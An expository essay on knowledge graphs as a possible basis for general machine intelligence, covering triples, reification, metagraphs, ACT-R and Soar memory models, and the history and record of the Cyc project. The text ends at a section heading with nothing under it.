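# Knowledge graphs as the basis of general machine intelligence: designs, trade-offs and consequences for control

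## Concepts as nodes, relations as links

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Each thing or concept is a node, each relation between two of them is a labelled link, and a program answers questions by following the links. Search engines and online shops rely on such graphs every day. Some researchers want to make a graph the basis of a general machine intelligence, a machine that could take on nearly any intellectual task that people can. Others would use a graph only as a reference memory for a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted in training, and some would not use a graph at all.

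In *Knowledge Graphs*, their introduction to the field, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that experts do not agree on a definition of "knowledge graph". They define it broadly as a graph of data meant to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world, with nodes for the things of interest and links for the relations between them.

### A graph of three facts

Three facts make a graph large enough to work with:

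- (Dallas, located in, Texas)
- (Texas, capital, Austin)
- (Texas, is a, US state)

Each line is a triple, which is one link together with its two ends. To answer "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?", a program starts at the node for Dallas, follows the link "located in" to Texas, then follows the link "capital" to Austin. The graph doesn't store this answer as a single fact, so the program has to join two facts to reach it. A question that needs two or more facts in sequence is called a multi-hop question. *Knowledge graphs* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2022) describes search in general this way, using the example of finding the friends of a person's friends. A program follows the "friend" links once, then follows them again from every node it reached.

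The mathematics is short. Let E be the set of entities (the nodes) and R the set of relation labels. A knowledge graph G is then a set of triples drawn from all the possible combinations:

G ⊆ E × R × E

Here E has four members (Dallas, Texas, Austin, US state) and R has three (located in, capital, is a), so there are 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 possible triples. The graph contains three of them. Most of the other 45 are false or meaningless, such as (Austin, capital, Dallas).

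A knowledge graph defined as a set of triples can hold each triple only once, and a triple has no identity beyond its three parts. Hogan and colleagues use the example of Michelle Bachelet, who was president of Chile from 2006 to 2010 and again from 2014 to 2018. Both terms produce the same triple, (Chile, president, Michelle Bachelet), so if someone attaches all four dates to it, the graph doesn't record which start date goes with which end date.

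A working system has a schema and a program as well as the triples that hold its content. The schema defines which kinds of node and link the graph allows and how they can be combined. For example, a "capital" link runs from a region to a city. The program searches the triples and draws conclusions from them, and it usually sits outside the graph.

Hogan and colleagues distinguish two uses of a schema. The first is to draw new conclusions. If every "capital" link ends at a city, a program that reads (Texas, capital, Austin) can add (Austin, is a, city). The second is to check the data, for example by flagging any state with no capital. The difference matters when someone enters a mistake such as (Texas, capital, oil). A program that uses the schema only to draw conclusions will infer that oil is a city, but one that checks whether each capital is already recorded as a city will flag the entry.

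de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026), in *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, draw a similar line through whole machines. The wiring of the modules is one thing and the organisation of knowledge is another. They compare a doctor who goes on observing, deciding, treating and evaluating in the same order for years, while splitting what used to be one disease into two and forming broader rules as cases accumulate. By the same token, two machines could hold identical graphs and behave nothing alike.

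### What plain triples leave out

Now add one more fact: Ann believes that the capital of Texas is Houston. It is an ordinary sentence, and it breaks the scheme.

Adding a triple to the graph asserts it, so recording Ann's belief as (Texas, capital, Houston) would give the Dallas question two answers. Making the whole sentence a single node, as in (Ann, believes, "the capital of Texas is Houston"), avoids asserting the error but leaves the belief unconnected to the nodes for Texas and Houston. A program searching for everyone who is wrong about Texas would not find Ann. Splitting the belief into (Ann, has belief about, Texas) and (Ann, believes in capital, Houston) works until Ann also believes that the capital of France is Lyon. The graph then doesn't show whether she thinks Houston is the capital of Texas or of France.

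The usual repair is reification, which means making a node that stands for the statement itself:

- (s1, is a, statement)
- (s1, subject, Texas)
- (s1, relation, capital)
- (s1, object, Houston)
- (Ann, believes, s1)

The four lines about s1 describe a claim without asserting it. But one sentence now takes five triples, and *Neurosymbolic Methods for Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2024), which encodes "Alice has known Bob since January 2022" in the same way, notes that this adds redundancy and complexity. Relations among more than two things have the same problem. Chaudhri and colleagues use the sentence "Los Angeles is between San Diego and San Jose along US 101", which relates four things, while a link connects only two. It can be written in triples, but they compare doing so to programming in assembly language.

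A neater solution is to let a link point to another link, as in (Ann, believes, (Texas, capital, Houston)). The Resource Description Framework (RDF), the main standard for triples on the web, is moving toward this. *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model*, which the web standards body W3C put out for review in April 2026, allows a triple to be the object of another triple without requiring the inner one to be true.

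The notation still doesn't define "believes", so somebody has to build that meaning, and a way to query it, on top of the triples. Pan, Hernandez and colleagues (2024) point out in *eSPARQL* that RDF's designers gave no meaning to nested statements of this kind, and they propose a query language that gives each statement one of four values: true, false, unknown or conflicted. A program could then look up what Ann or a group believes, and the result would be "conflicted" where Ann says Houston and her brother denies it. Beliefs can also be about other beliefs, as when Bob believes that Ann believes something about Texas.

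A metagraph builds the nesting into the structure. *Folding and Unfolding on Metagraphs* (Goertzel, 2020) starts from the hypergraph, a graph in which one link may join more than two nodes, and lets links also point to other links or to whole regions of the graph. In the paper's formal version, each link has a type and a list of numbered targets, and a separate list records which target connects to what, with 0 standing for a link as a whole. Take a link b of type "belief", whose target 1 is the believer and whose target 2 is the thing believed, and a link c of type "capital" that joins Texas to Houston. Ann's mistaken belief that Houston is the capital of Texas is then represented by the connection (b, c, 2, 0), which joins the second target of b to the whole of c. Because c is now stored as a real link, it also needs a mark to separate what Ann believes from what the program treats as true.

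Hypergraphs and metagraphs are more convenient and faster to use than ordinary graphs, which could be a large gain for a machine that must constantly reason about who believes what. Menezes and Roth (2019), in *Semantic Hypergraphs*, argue that graphs of triples lose information that hypergraphs keep, including relations among many things and "propositions about propositions". That claim is too strong, since the five triples above do express Ann's belief. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes a design for general machine intelligence built around a metagraph called the Atomspace, makes the narrower and more defensible claim that ordinary graphs can encode a metagraph, but the usual methods of searching and indexing them do not suit the encoding.

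### Matching, inheriting and applying rules

A program does nearly everything with a graph using a few operations, and the Dallas graph is big enough to show three of them.

Pattern matching is the most basic. A pattern is a group of triples with variables in some of the places, and a match is any way of filling the variables so that every resulting triple is in the graph. With question marks for variables, the Dallas question becomes:

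(Dallas, located in, ?s), (?s, is a, US state), (?s, capital, ?c)

The only match is ?s = Texas and ?c = Austin. The middle condition, that ?s is a US state, matters if somebody adds (Dallas, located in, United States) and (United States, capital, Washington). Following two links from Dallas then leads to Washington as well as Austin, and only this condition removes the wrong answer.

Even here the result depends partly on the program. The pattern (?x, located in, ?s), (?y, located in, ?s) looks for two places in the same state. Hogan and colleagues explain that query languages differ on whether one link may match two parts of a pattern. SPARQL, the standard language for RDF, allows this, so running the pattern on the original three facts returns Dallas paired with itself. Cypher, a language for a different family of graph databases, forbids it and returns nothing.

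Programs also differ in how they treat missing facts. The graph has no triple stating that Houston is the capital of Texas. Under the closed-world assumption, common in ordinary databases, a program treats missing facts as false, so it answers "Is Houston the capital?" with no. Under the open-world assumption, the answer is "unknown", unless the schema specifies that a state has exactly one capital and that Austin and Houston are different cities. Open-world reasoning suits a graph that will never be complete, but a machine that uses it will rarely answer with a definite no.

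Nodes inherit properties through "is a" links. A graph can store once, at the node for US state, that a state's legislature has two chambers. Every node with an "is a" link to US state, such as Texas, then inherits that property. Nebraska, however, has one chamber. The classic remedy is to treat the inherited property as a default. The program looks first at the node itself, then follows the "is a" links upward and stops at the first value it finds. A "one chamber" stored at Nebraska therefore overrides the "two chambers" stored at US state.

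The drawback of allowing exceptions is that new facts can cancel old conclusions. This never happens under the subclass rules that Hogan and colleagues set out, which have no exceptions; whatever belongs to a class belongs to every class above it. In a graph with exceptions, a program that has concluded that Nebraska's legislature has two chambers must withdraw that conclusion when the exception is added, along with anything it derived from it. And if a node has two parents with opposite defaults, the rule of taking the nearest default may not resolve the conflict.

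Applying a rule means adding triples whenever a pattern matches. One rule for the Dallas graph could be:

if (?x, capital, ?y), then (?y, located in, ?x)

Inference means deriving new statements from those already stored. For example, given the rule that a place's capital is located in that place, a program can use (Texas, capital, Austin) to derive (Austin, located in, Texas), which nobody entered. It can then apply other rules to the result. With a second rule that if A is located in B and B is located in C, then A is located in C, and the fact that Texas is located in the United States, the program also derives that Austin is located in the United States.

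Unlike these rules, which hold more or less always, many useful rules have exceptions. Chaudhri and colleagues give the example of Fernando, who likes the minty smell of some leaves at a plant shop and buys a plant. To explain the purchase, a program applies three rules: a plant with minty leaves is itself minty, a person who likes a property of a thing likes the thing, and a person who likes a thing may buy it. The "may" in the last rule is hard to represent because a bare triple is either in the graph or not. A likely statement therefore needs numbers attached to record how far the evidence supports it. Researchers call these numbers a truth value.

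### From semantic networks to language models

The idea is about as old as artificial intelligence. Richard Richens built a network of concepts for machine translation in Cambridge in 1956, and in the 1960s M. Ross Quillian developed semantic networks as a model of how people store the meanings of words. Psychologists later added spreading activation, in which a node in use makes its neighbours easier to retrieve. In 1974 Marvin Minsky proposed frames, which are bundles of knowledge about a typical situation, with slots to fill and default values for unfilled slots. The phrase "knowledge graph" was in print by 1972, according to Hogan and colleagues, but its present use dates from 2012, when Google announced its Knowledge Graph. Several other companies followed.

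Semantic networks have changed since Quillian's day mainly in size. Early ones had thousands of objects, while Wikidata, the open graph that volunteers edit for Wikipedia and other users, had over 90 million in 2021, with more than a billion relationships among them. Chaudhri and colleagues point out that today's graphs hold plain facts for search and analysis, with much less of the elaborate inference that early researchers wanted. The commercial success of knowledge graphs is therefore good evidence that triples scale, but weak evidence that a mind could be built on them.

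Meanwhile another way of storing knowledge overtook the graph, and it needs three terms.

A vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, a concept or a relation. The simplest way to make one, which Chaudhri and colleagues describe, is to count how often a word appears next to every other word in a large body of text, then compress the counts into a shorter list. "Austin" and "Houston" get similar vectors because people write similar things about them. Measuring similarity takes little compute and works well for words that nobody has put in a schema, but it doesn't establish facts, such as which of the two cities is the state capital.

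Weights are the numbers that a neural network adjusts in training. The network takes in a vector, multiplies its entries by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this over many layers to produce an output. Training repeatedly compares the output with the right one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The network's knowledge is in its weights, but no single weight is labelled "Texas", and there is no separate record of the state's capital that a person could look up or delete.

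A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it is now the core of most general AI systems. Given the words "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is", a good one makes "Austin" the most probable continuation, without consulting a triple. Chaudhri and colleagues, writing in early 2022, complained that web search could find who was prime minister of Britain in October 1956 but not who was prime minister when Theresa May was born. That was a fair criticism of the search engines of the time, but it is now a weak argument against neural networks in general.

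### Three uses of the word "graph"

People who argue about graphs and machine intelligence often have different objects in mind. A good way to distinguish these objects is to delete the link from Texas to Austin and ask the Dallas question again.

In the most common design, a program looks up facts in the graph. Deleting the link between "Texas" and "Austin" removes that fact from the graph, but a language model that uses the graph may still answer "Austin" from its weights. In a design such as Hyperon, the graph is meant to be the machine's central memory, and the programs that work on it are themselves part of the graph. If the graph is the machine's whole memory, deleting the link removes the knowledge, unless the machine can derive it again from other links. Researchers who study neural networks also draw graphs to show which internal parts influence which. Such a graph may well contain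 a node labelled "Texas", but erasing a link from it doesn't change the network.

The claim that a machine "has a graph inside" could mean that people can edit its knowledge line by line, or only that they have a partial map of that knowledge.

Supporters of these designs disagree on four questions. The first is who builds the graph and keeps it correct. Somebody or something had to supply each of the three facts about Texas, and a general machine would need an enormous number of facts, many of which nobody has written down. The second is speed, because Ann's beliefs, exceptions and rules all make a graph more expressive but give the program more to search through. The third is whether people can read the result. Menezes and Roth sort methods of handling language by whether people can inspect them and whether the methods adapt, and find that most do only one or the other. People can easily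 read a graph of three triples, but it is much less obvious that anybody could predict what a machine will do from a billion of them. The fourth is whether people can correct and control a machine through its graph, so that changing the link from Texas to Austin reliably changes what the machine concludes and does.

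## The case from human memory

One argument for building a general intelligence on a graph is based on human memory. If people store knowledge as linked concepts and can apply it to almost any task, then a machine with the same kind of memory copies a design that works. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether human memory is structured this way, mostly by timing people as they answer easy questions. It is much harder to test whether this structure is what makes people so capable.

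### Timing people as they follow links

In 1969 Quillian and the psychologist Allan Collins used Quillian's semantic network to predict how long people would take to judge whether a sentence is true. In the network, robin inherits "breathes" from animal, just as Texas inherits a two-chamber legislature from US state. If human memory works this way, a person follows one "is a" link to confirm that a robin is a bird and two to confirm that a robin is an animal, so the second judgement should take longer. Collins and Quillian showed people short sentences like these and had them press one button for true and another for false. As predicted, people took longer with each extra level.

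Later experiments contradicted the strict hierarchy. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that an ostrich is, although both are one link from "bird". Conrad found that part of the delay came from how often people associate a property with a word, regardless of the distance between them. Smith, Shoben and Rips explained results like these without links. They treated each concept as a set of features and the judgement as a comparison of two sets, which is quick for robins because they share many features with a typical bird.

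Collins and Elizabeth Loftus replied in 1975 with a fuller theory of spreading activation. Links now had different strengths, and activation spread from both "robin" and "bird" until it met. Stronger links give quicker answers. The theory also explains priming, in which people recognise "doctor" faster just after reading "nurse". Activation even seems to cross two links. McNamara and Altarriba (1988), in *Depth of spreading activation revisited*, found that "lion" primes "stripes", by way of "tiger", when people have to decide whether a string of letters is a word. Earlier experimenters had found this only when people read the word aloud.

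"Lion, tiger, stripes" is a two-link chain like "Dallas, Texas, Austin", but activation only makes the last node easier to retrieve. It doesn't establish how that node relates to the first, which is needed to answer the Dallas question. A theory with adjustable link strengths is also hard to refute, since almost any pattern of response times will fit some set of strengths.

### One retrieval, worked through

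John Anderson proposed a rule for the strengths. Anderson (1983) described long-term memory as a network in which the links from a node share its activation, so each extra link leaves less for the others. His work led to ACT-R, a cognitive architecture, which means a fixed set of memories and processes on which people can build programs for many different tasks. ACT-R's main purpose is to simulate human thought. Leaving out a term for random noise, it computes the retrieval of a fact like this:

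Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ Wⱼ Sⱼᵢ

Sⱼᵢ = S − ln(fanⱼ)

Tᵢ = F e^(−Aᵢ)

Aᵢ is the activation of fact i. Its base level, Bᵢ, is higher the more recently and more often the program has used the fact. The sum adds the activation that the fact receives from the concepts now in use. Each of these concepts, j, has a weight Wⱼ and a strength of association Sⱼᵢ with the fact. The weights are equal and add up to 1. The fan of a concept is the number of facts that contain it, plus one, because ACT-R also associates each concept with itself. S and F are constants that researchers fit to the data, and Tᵢ is the retrieval time in seconds.

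Anderson ran the matching experiment in 1974. Participants studied 26 sentences such as "A hippie is in the park", in which each person and each place appeared once, twice or three times. They then judged whether they had studied each of a mix of old and new sentences. The ACT-R tutorial *Unit 5* (2005) reproduces the experiment with S = 1.6, F = 0.63 and a base level of 0 for every sentence.

Take "The hippie is in the bank". The hippie appears in three sentences and the bank in two, so their fans are 4 and 3:

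- activation from "hippie": 0.5 × (1.6 − ln 4) = 0.107
- activation from "bank": 0.5 × (1.6 − ln 3) = 0.251
- total activation: 0.358
- retrieval time: 0.63 × e^(−0.358) = 0.441 seconds

The other two hippie sentences receive only the 0.107, so the model retrieves the correct one. Reading the words, requesting the retrieval and pressing the key take another 0.83 seconds, for a total of 1.271 seconds, compared with 1.222 seconds for people.

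The table gives all the times for sentences that participants had studied, in seconds, with people first and ACT-R second.

| | Person in 1 sentence | Person in 2 | Person in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Place in 1 sentence** | 1.111 / 1.084 | 1.174 / 1.142 | 1.222 / 1.190 |
| **Place in 2** | 1.167 / 1.142 | 1.198 / 1.212 | 1.222 / 1.271 |
| **Place in 3** | 1.153 / 1.190 | 1.233 / 1.271 | 1.357 / 1.339 |

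Psychologists call this slowing the fan effect. It also appears for new sentences, which ACT-R rejects by retrieving a studied sentence that shares the person or the place and then detecting the mismatch. With two fitted constants, ACT-R matches human response times well across both kinds of sentence. The correlation is 0.864 and the mean deviation is 49 milliseconds, while the human averages span 360 milliseconds.

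ACT-R's equations treat people and places alike, so they predict that a new sentence will take 1.358 seconds whether its place has appeared three times and its person twice, or the other way round. But participants took 1.471 seconds in the first case and 1.291 in the second. Some psychologists think that people instead build mental models of whole situations. They point to small places such as telephone booths, where putting one person in several places slows participants down less than putting several people in one place. The number of links is the same, so the meaning of the facts must matter as well.

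### Soar's three long-term memories

Soar, a cognitive architecture from the early 1980s, is instead meant for building general AI agents. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, shows that the two architectures have much in common. Both represent facts as triples and use activation to favour some facts over others. Activation spreads one level in ACT-R but can spread further in Soar.

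Soar's working memory, which holds the current situation, is a single connected graph. Its long-term memory of facts holds many separate graphs (*Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture*, 2024), which a program brings into working memory when it needs them. Soar also stores rules for how to act and snapshots of past states of working memory, called episodes.

Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, illustrates the division of labour with a puzzle. A Soar agent is told to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when it last saw the sister of the person the word now names. The agent uses rules to interpret the instructions and a visual system to turn the word into "MOM". It then looks up its mother's sister in its graph of facts, searches its episodic memory for their last meeting, and uses rules again to reply. The graph supplies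 essential information, but other parts of the agent do the reasoning.

Storing all knowledge as rules has a drawback, because a rule works in only one direction. A program can't use the rule "if the question is the capital of Texas, answer Austin" to work out which state has Austin as its capital. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) gives it as an advantage of Soar's memory for facts that any part of a stored item can serve as the cue. One triple about Texas and Austin therefore answers both questions.

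Both architectures can also turn facts back into rules. Suppose an agent answers the Dallas question by retrieving Texas and then Austin. It can combine those steps into a new rule that goes straight from the question to the answer, which saves time. If somebody later deletes the link from Texas to Austin, the agent may still answer "Austin", because the new rule doesn't use that link.

### Language models that write the rules

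People have traditionally written the rules and facts for such agents by hand, but recent projects try to use language models instead. *NL2CA* (2025) uses a language model to turn people's ordinary-language descriptions of their own experience into formal logic, and then into rules for a cognitive agent. It tests the agent in driving simulations. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to generate rules for Soar.

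Bajaj and colleagues used a language model to convert loose text into structured knowledge for ACT-R to reason with, which greatly reduced the manual work, according to *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025). Wu and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, training the language model Llama 2 on ACT-R's expert decisions to see whether the architecture's knowledge could be transferred to the network. Soar's *Publications* list for 2025 includes work by Wray, Kirk and Laird on applying design patterns from cognitive architectures to agents built on language models.

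This could remove much of the labour, and it at least produces written rules that people can check. It is weaker evidence that the graph is the source of general intelligence, because if a language model has to supply the knowledge, much of the breadth comes from that model. Driving simulations are also a narrow test for an agent meant to handle almost any task.

### Human timing and general competence

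Fitting reaction times doesn't show that a design will scale to general competence. Laird's comparison of ACT-R and Soar suggests that matching human behavior conflicts with that goal, because in two cases the more human design is the less capable one. ACT-R confines working memory to a fixed set of small buffers, while Soar sets no limit. Laird judges that having no limit makes complex agents easier to build but makes Soar less likely to capture how people manage short-term memory. Soar also learns a new rule all at once, and researchers had to modify it to learn each rule several times before using it so that it would closely match human learning.

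The fan effect creates a similar problem. With the tutorial's settings and two concepts in use, the three equations reduce to one:

retrieval time = 0.127 × √(fan of one concept × fan of the other)

In Anderson's experiment no fan went above 4, but in a large knowledge graph "Texas" might occur in thousands of facts. If two concepts each occurred in 1,000 facts, retrieving a fact that joins them would take about 127 seconds. Raising S doesn't help, because it speeds up every retrieval by the same factor. If practice had given the fact a base level of 10, which the ACT-R tutorial gives to familiar word meanings, the time would drop to about 6 milliseconds. People also seem to escape the fan effect for material they have learned very thoroughly, as Hayes-Roth reported in 1977. But a general machine often needs a fact it has never used before, and the equations predict an impractically long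 wait for it.

Nobody fitted the equations to graphs of that size, so this is more a warning about extrapolation than a refutation. But it does expose the awkward assumption in the tutorial's model that only the studied sentences count, even though participants already knew a great deal about banks and parks. *The fan effect in overlapping data sets and logical inference* (Kwok, West and Kelly) reports three experiments with more complicated sets of facts, and the results also raised the question of which memories count towards the fan. Until that is settled, the model's fit to 26 sentences is weak evidence about a memory with millions.

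The architects can reasonably reply that they never rested their case on reaction times alone. Laird presents Soar as a test of the hypothesis that regularities above the level of neurons are enough to capture how the human mind functions. On this view, timing data help to choose between possible structures, and competence has to come from memories, rules and learning working together. Soar's record gives this view some support, since people have used the same architecture for robots, computer games and large simulations. Laird also finds it striking that ACT-R and Soar ended up with such similar memories and ways of learning despite their different goals.

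That similarity would be stronger evidence if the two projects had developed in isolation, but researchers from both have worked together on a shared theory, the Common Model of Cognition. Running many agents on one architecture shows that the architecture is reusable, but not that any one agent is general, because each still needs knowledge suited to its task. A language model can attempt a new task from a written request, which is closer to the kind of generality at issue.

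*Simulating Human Cognition* (2026) goes too far the other way when it objects that fixed rules and predefined symbols make these architectures hard to scale and to adapt to modern language models. Soar's structure is fixed, but it learns new rules as it runs. The strongest part of the human-memory argument is the use of activation to choose what to retrieve. Any machine with a billion facts must ignore nearly all of them at any moment, and recent use, frequent use and links to the current task are sensible guides to which ones it will need. Related ideas appear in Hyperon's allocation of attention and in programs that find facts for language models with PageRank, which scores nodes by the links that lead to them.

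An agent can choose only among facts that have already been stored. Soar records its episodes automatically, but a fact enters its general knowledge only when the agent deliberately saves it. *Analogical Concept Memory for Architectures Implementing the Common Model of Cognition* (2022) describes how an agent acquires general knowledge of the world as a crucial, unanswered question. It adds a memory that forms concepts by comparing similar experiences, while Kirk and Laird have people teach the agent through conversation. Children learn in both ways, but it takes them years, and they start with a great deal of knowledge that no one has to teach them.

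## The case for writing common sense down by hand

Soar's designers left open how an agent should get its general knowledge. Douglas Lenat proposed that people type it in. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down in formal logic the common sense that adults take for granted. He planned to write down only enough for the machine to learn the rest by reading.

### Learning at the edge of what is known

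Lenat came to this view after his own learning programs stalled. AM, his 1976 doctoral project, searched for new mathematical concepts by applying about 250 rules of thumb to 115 starting concepts. It got as far as prime numbers and then stopped finding interesting concepts. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb. It helped Lenat win a war-game tournament two years running, but it stalled as well.

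In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) argues that learning programs don't keep going until they become generally intelligent because they start with too little knowledge. Most learning happens at the fringe of what the learner already knows, so those who know more learn faster, and a program that knows almost nothing has little fringe to learn from. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat adds the Breadth Hypothesis, which holds that to cope with something unexpected, a machine must fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant field. For example, comparing the treatment of an infection to fighting a war requires knowing something about wars.

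Lenat (1995) argues that a machine couldn't pick up this basic knowledge from books because it isn't in them. Two of his examples are that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter while half a table is not a table. Writers leave such things out because stating them would confuse or insult the reader.

Readers need common sense to understand a text. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Here "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is replaced with "roof", it refers to the barn. A reader can tell which is meant only by knowing that horses have heads and barns have roofs. So a machine can't get common sense by reading, because it needs common sense before it can learn that way. Lenat concluded that people had to supply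 it first.

This argument was strong in 1984, but language models have weakened it a lot. Perhaps nobody writes that people believe cats can breathe, but people who assume it write millions of sentences about cats, and a network trained to predict those sentences can learn the assumption. Lenat and Marcus reply that ChatGPT gave a wrong answer when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. One wrong answer from a 2023 chatbot is weak evidence that text can't teach common sense.

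### A language richer than triples

Cyc began with a notation much like today's knowledge graphs. By the late 1980s its builders had moved to CycL, a logical language with variables, statements about other statements, and quantifiers, which are the logical forms of "every" and "there is". Lenat and Marcus show why quantifiers matter with two sentences that look alike, "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother":

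- ∃x ∀y: there is one x who is king of every Swede y
- ∀y ∃x: for every Swede y there is some x who is y's mother

The order of the quantifiers "for every" and "there exists" determines whether a logical statement means that everyone has the same king or that everyone has a mother, but not necessarily the same one. A plain triple cannot record that order.

General rules also save a lot of typing. To establish that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are different individuals, a program could use the fact that no moose is a mouse. But covering the 10,000 most common types of living thing this way would take on the order of 10,000² = 100 million facts. Cyc's builders instead linked it to the standard classification of species and added one rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one falls under the other. The best argument for expert authors is that a well-chosen rule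 like this can replace a hundred million triples.

Almost all of Cyc's rules hold only by default, so Cyc collects arguments for and against each answer and applies other rules to choose between them. Suppose Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but in Lenat and Marcus's example most people in Vitoria speak Basque. Cyc prefers the more specific argument and concludes that Fred speaks Basque. In the same way, the fact that Nebraska's legislature has one chamber would override the general rule that state legislatures have two.

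### Contexts that can disagree

Each statement in Cyc belongs to a context, or microtheory, whose assumptions apply to everything in it. Statements in a context for 2023, for example, don't each need to begin with "In the year 2023". Contexts also inherit from one another, so the one for Canadian professional hockey includes whatever is true of hockey and of professional sport. Lenat and Marcus count about 10,000 named contexts.

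Statements in different contexts can contradict each other without harm. Cyc can have several Jedi in its Star Wars context and none in its real-world context. Ann's belief that Houston is the capital of Texas, which took five triples to record safely, needs only one statement in a context for Ann's beliefs. Houston was the capital of the Republic of Texas from 1837 to 1839, and a context for 1838 can record that while a present-day context records the current capital.

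The hard part is combining contexts. Suppose the general context has the rule that people who want to meet a governor go to the state capital. Combined with Ann's belief that Houston is the capital, this rule correctly predicts that she will drive to Houston, but it must not lead Cyc to conclude that the governor works there. Cyc therefore needs rules about when a conclusion can pass from one context to another, and people have to write those too.

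### The Dallas question in Cyc

In simplified CycL, the question looks like this:

(and (physicallyLocatedIn Dallas ?s) (isa ?s USState) (capital ?s ?c))

A general theorem prover, a program that can in principle work with any statement in the language, would search for a chain of "located in" links. Cyc has a faster way. One of its specialised reasoners handles relations that carry over from link to link, and it works out every consequence of them in advance. Take this chain of eight places:

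Dallas → Dallas County → Texas → United States → North America → Earth → solar system → Milky Way

The seven links produce 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 stored pairs, including (Dallas, Texas) and (Dallas, Milky Way). Cyc looks up the seven places that contain Dallas, keeps the only one that is a US state, and looks up its capital in the context for today. The answer is Austin, while the same steps in Ann's context lead to Houston. Cyc can print every step with the source of each fact.

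The shortcut requires upkeep. If the link from Texas to the United States is deleted, 15 of the 28 pairs no longer follow from the remaining links, because each of the three places up to and including Texas was paired with each of the five beyond it.

Cyc had 20 specialised reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Some are broad, like the one for locations, while others do a single job, such as balancing chemical equations. They take turns on a problem. The one that can make progress most efficiently goes first, and then all of them examine what remains. When Cyc is too slow for a customer, its staff show the reasoning to human experts, ask how they would solve the problem in fewer steps, and often turn the answer into a new reasoner.

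Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat seemed at first to see the search for correct inferences as the main problem. Cyc's general theorem prover never solved it. In a footnote to his 2023 paper, Lenat admits that over a million queries in a row that reached the prover as a last resort had timed out. His team had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

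Errors can also accumulate in long arguments. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps within seconds. If each step held in 99% of cases, independently of the others, the whole argument would hold in 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of cases. Real steps aren't independent, and weighing counterarguments should catch some of the errors. Still, an argument that people can check line by line can easily end in a false conclusion, as Lenat and Marcus themselves warn.

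### Forty years of forecasts

Cyc started at MCC, a research consortium in Texas that American technology companies had formed in response to Japanese competition. About ten years later, Lenat moved the project into his company, Cycorp. The table compares Cyc's size with what he expected. The sizes for 1990 to 2015 come from his own reports and interviews.

| Year | Statements in Cyc | Lenat's expectation |
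|---|---|---|
| 1990 | about 1 million, before a major rewrite | enough knowledge by 1995 to learn mainly by reading |
| 1995 | about 1 million | learning by itself within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million statements by 2007, and all that humanity knows by 2011 |
| 2015 | 15 million | 95% of the way to learning by itself |
| 2025 | about 30 million | (Lenat died in 2023) |

Lenat's estimate of how many rules common sense requires also grew. In the interview *CYC-O*, WIRED asked him why it had gone from 1 million to 2 million to 4 million. He replied that his team had drastically underestimated how ambiguous people are, and that another 20 to 40 million items had to be added over the next decade.

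mjtsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes the bluntest verdict on the project, from a history that Yuxi Liu based on archival research. Liu concludes that Cyc failed, after 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. At 30 million statements, that is about $7 each.

These totals also allow a rough test of Lenat's theory that knowing more makes learning faster. If he was right, each worker's output should have climbed steeply as Cyc grew. *CYC*, Lenat's 1995 progress report, gives about a million hand-written axioms for 100 person-years of work, or 10,000 per person-year. The next 29 million took about 1,900 person-years, or roughly 15,000 per person-year. Within that average, the work needed for each statement fell steeply after 2015, perhaps to a seventh of its earlier level. Even a sevenfold gain over three decades is far from a machine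 that teaches itself, and it may partly reflect easier work. By then Cycorp was writing rules for particular customers, and a business rule that already exists on paper is much easier to formalise than common sense.

### What Cycorp sold

Cyc found paying customers. American government agencies supplied about half of Cycorp's revenue in the decade to 2005, much of it for intelligence work. One product was a terrorism database with over 200,000 statements, which analysts could query in restricted English. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes the later turn to business, when Lenat considered Cyc's general knowledge essentially complete. A new company, Lucid, was selling Cyc to banks and planning a personal assistant. It was also working with the Cleveland Clinic on software that would let doctors type "Find patients with bacteria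 after a pericardial window" and get a list of patients for a study, with the reasons for choosing each one.

The best evidence that common sense is reusable also comes from the clinic. Lenat said in 2019 that the work there had needed 120,000 new statements, about 0.5% of Cyc, and that 95% of the statements used to answer the clinic's questions had been in Cyc already. If so, most of the knowledge a new customer needs is already in Cyc. But the 95% figure doesn't show how many answers Cyc would have got wrong without those existing statements. Cycorp could measure this by running the same questions with and without the general knowledge, but it has published no such test.

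Outsiders have had little evidence by which to judge Cyc. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, both sympathetic to symbolic methods, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. In 2017 Cycorp discontinued OpenCyc, a free version containing part of Cyc's knowledge. The company was still in business in 2025, funded by commercial contracts, but its known products resemble the data-integration and expert-advice software that other firms sell. They show that Cyc can be useful, but Lenat set out to prove a much larger claim.

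### Cyc as a check on language models

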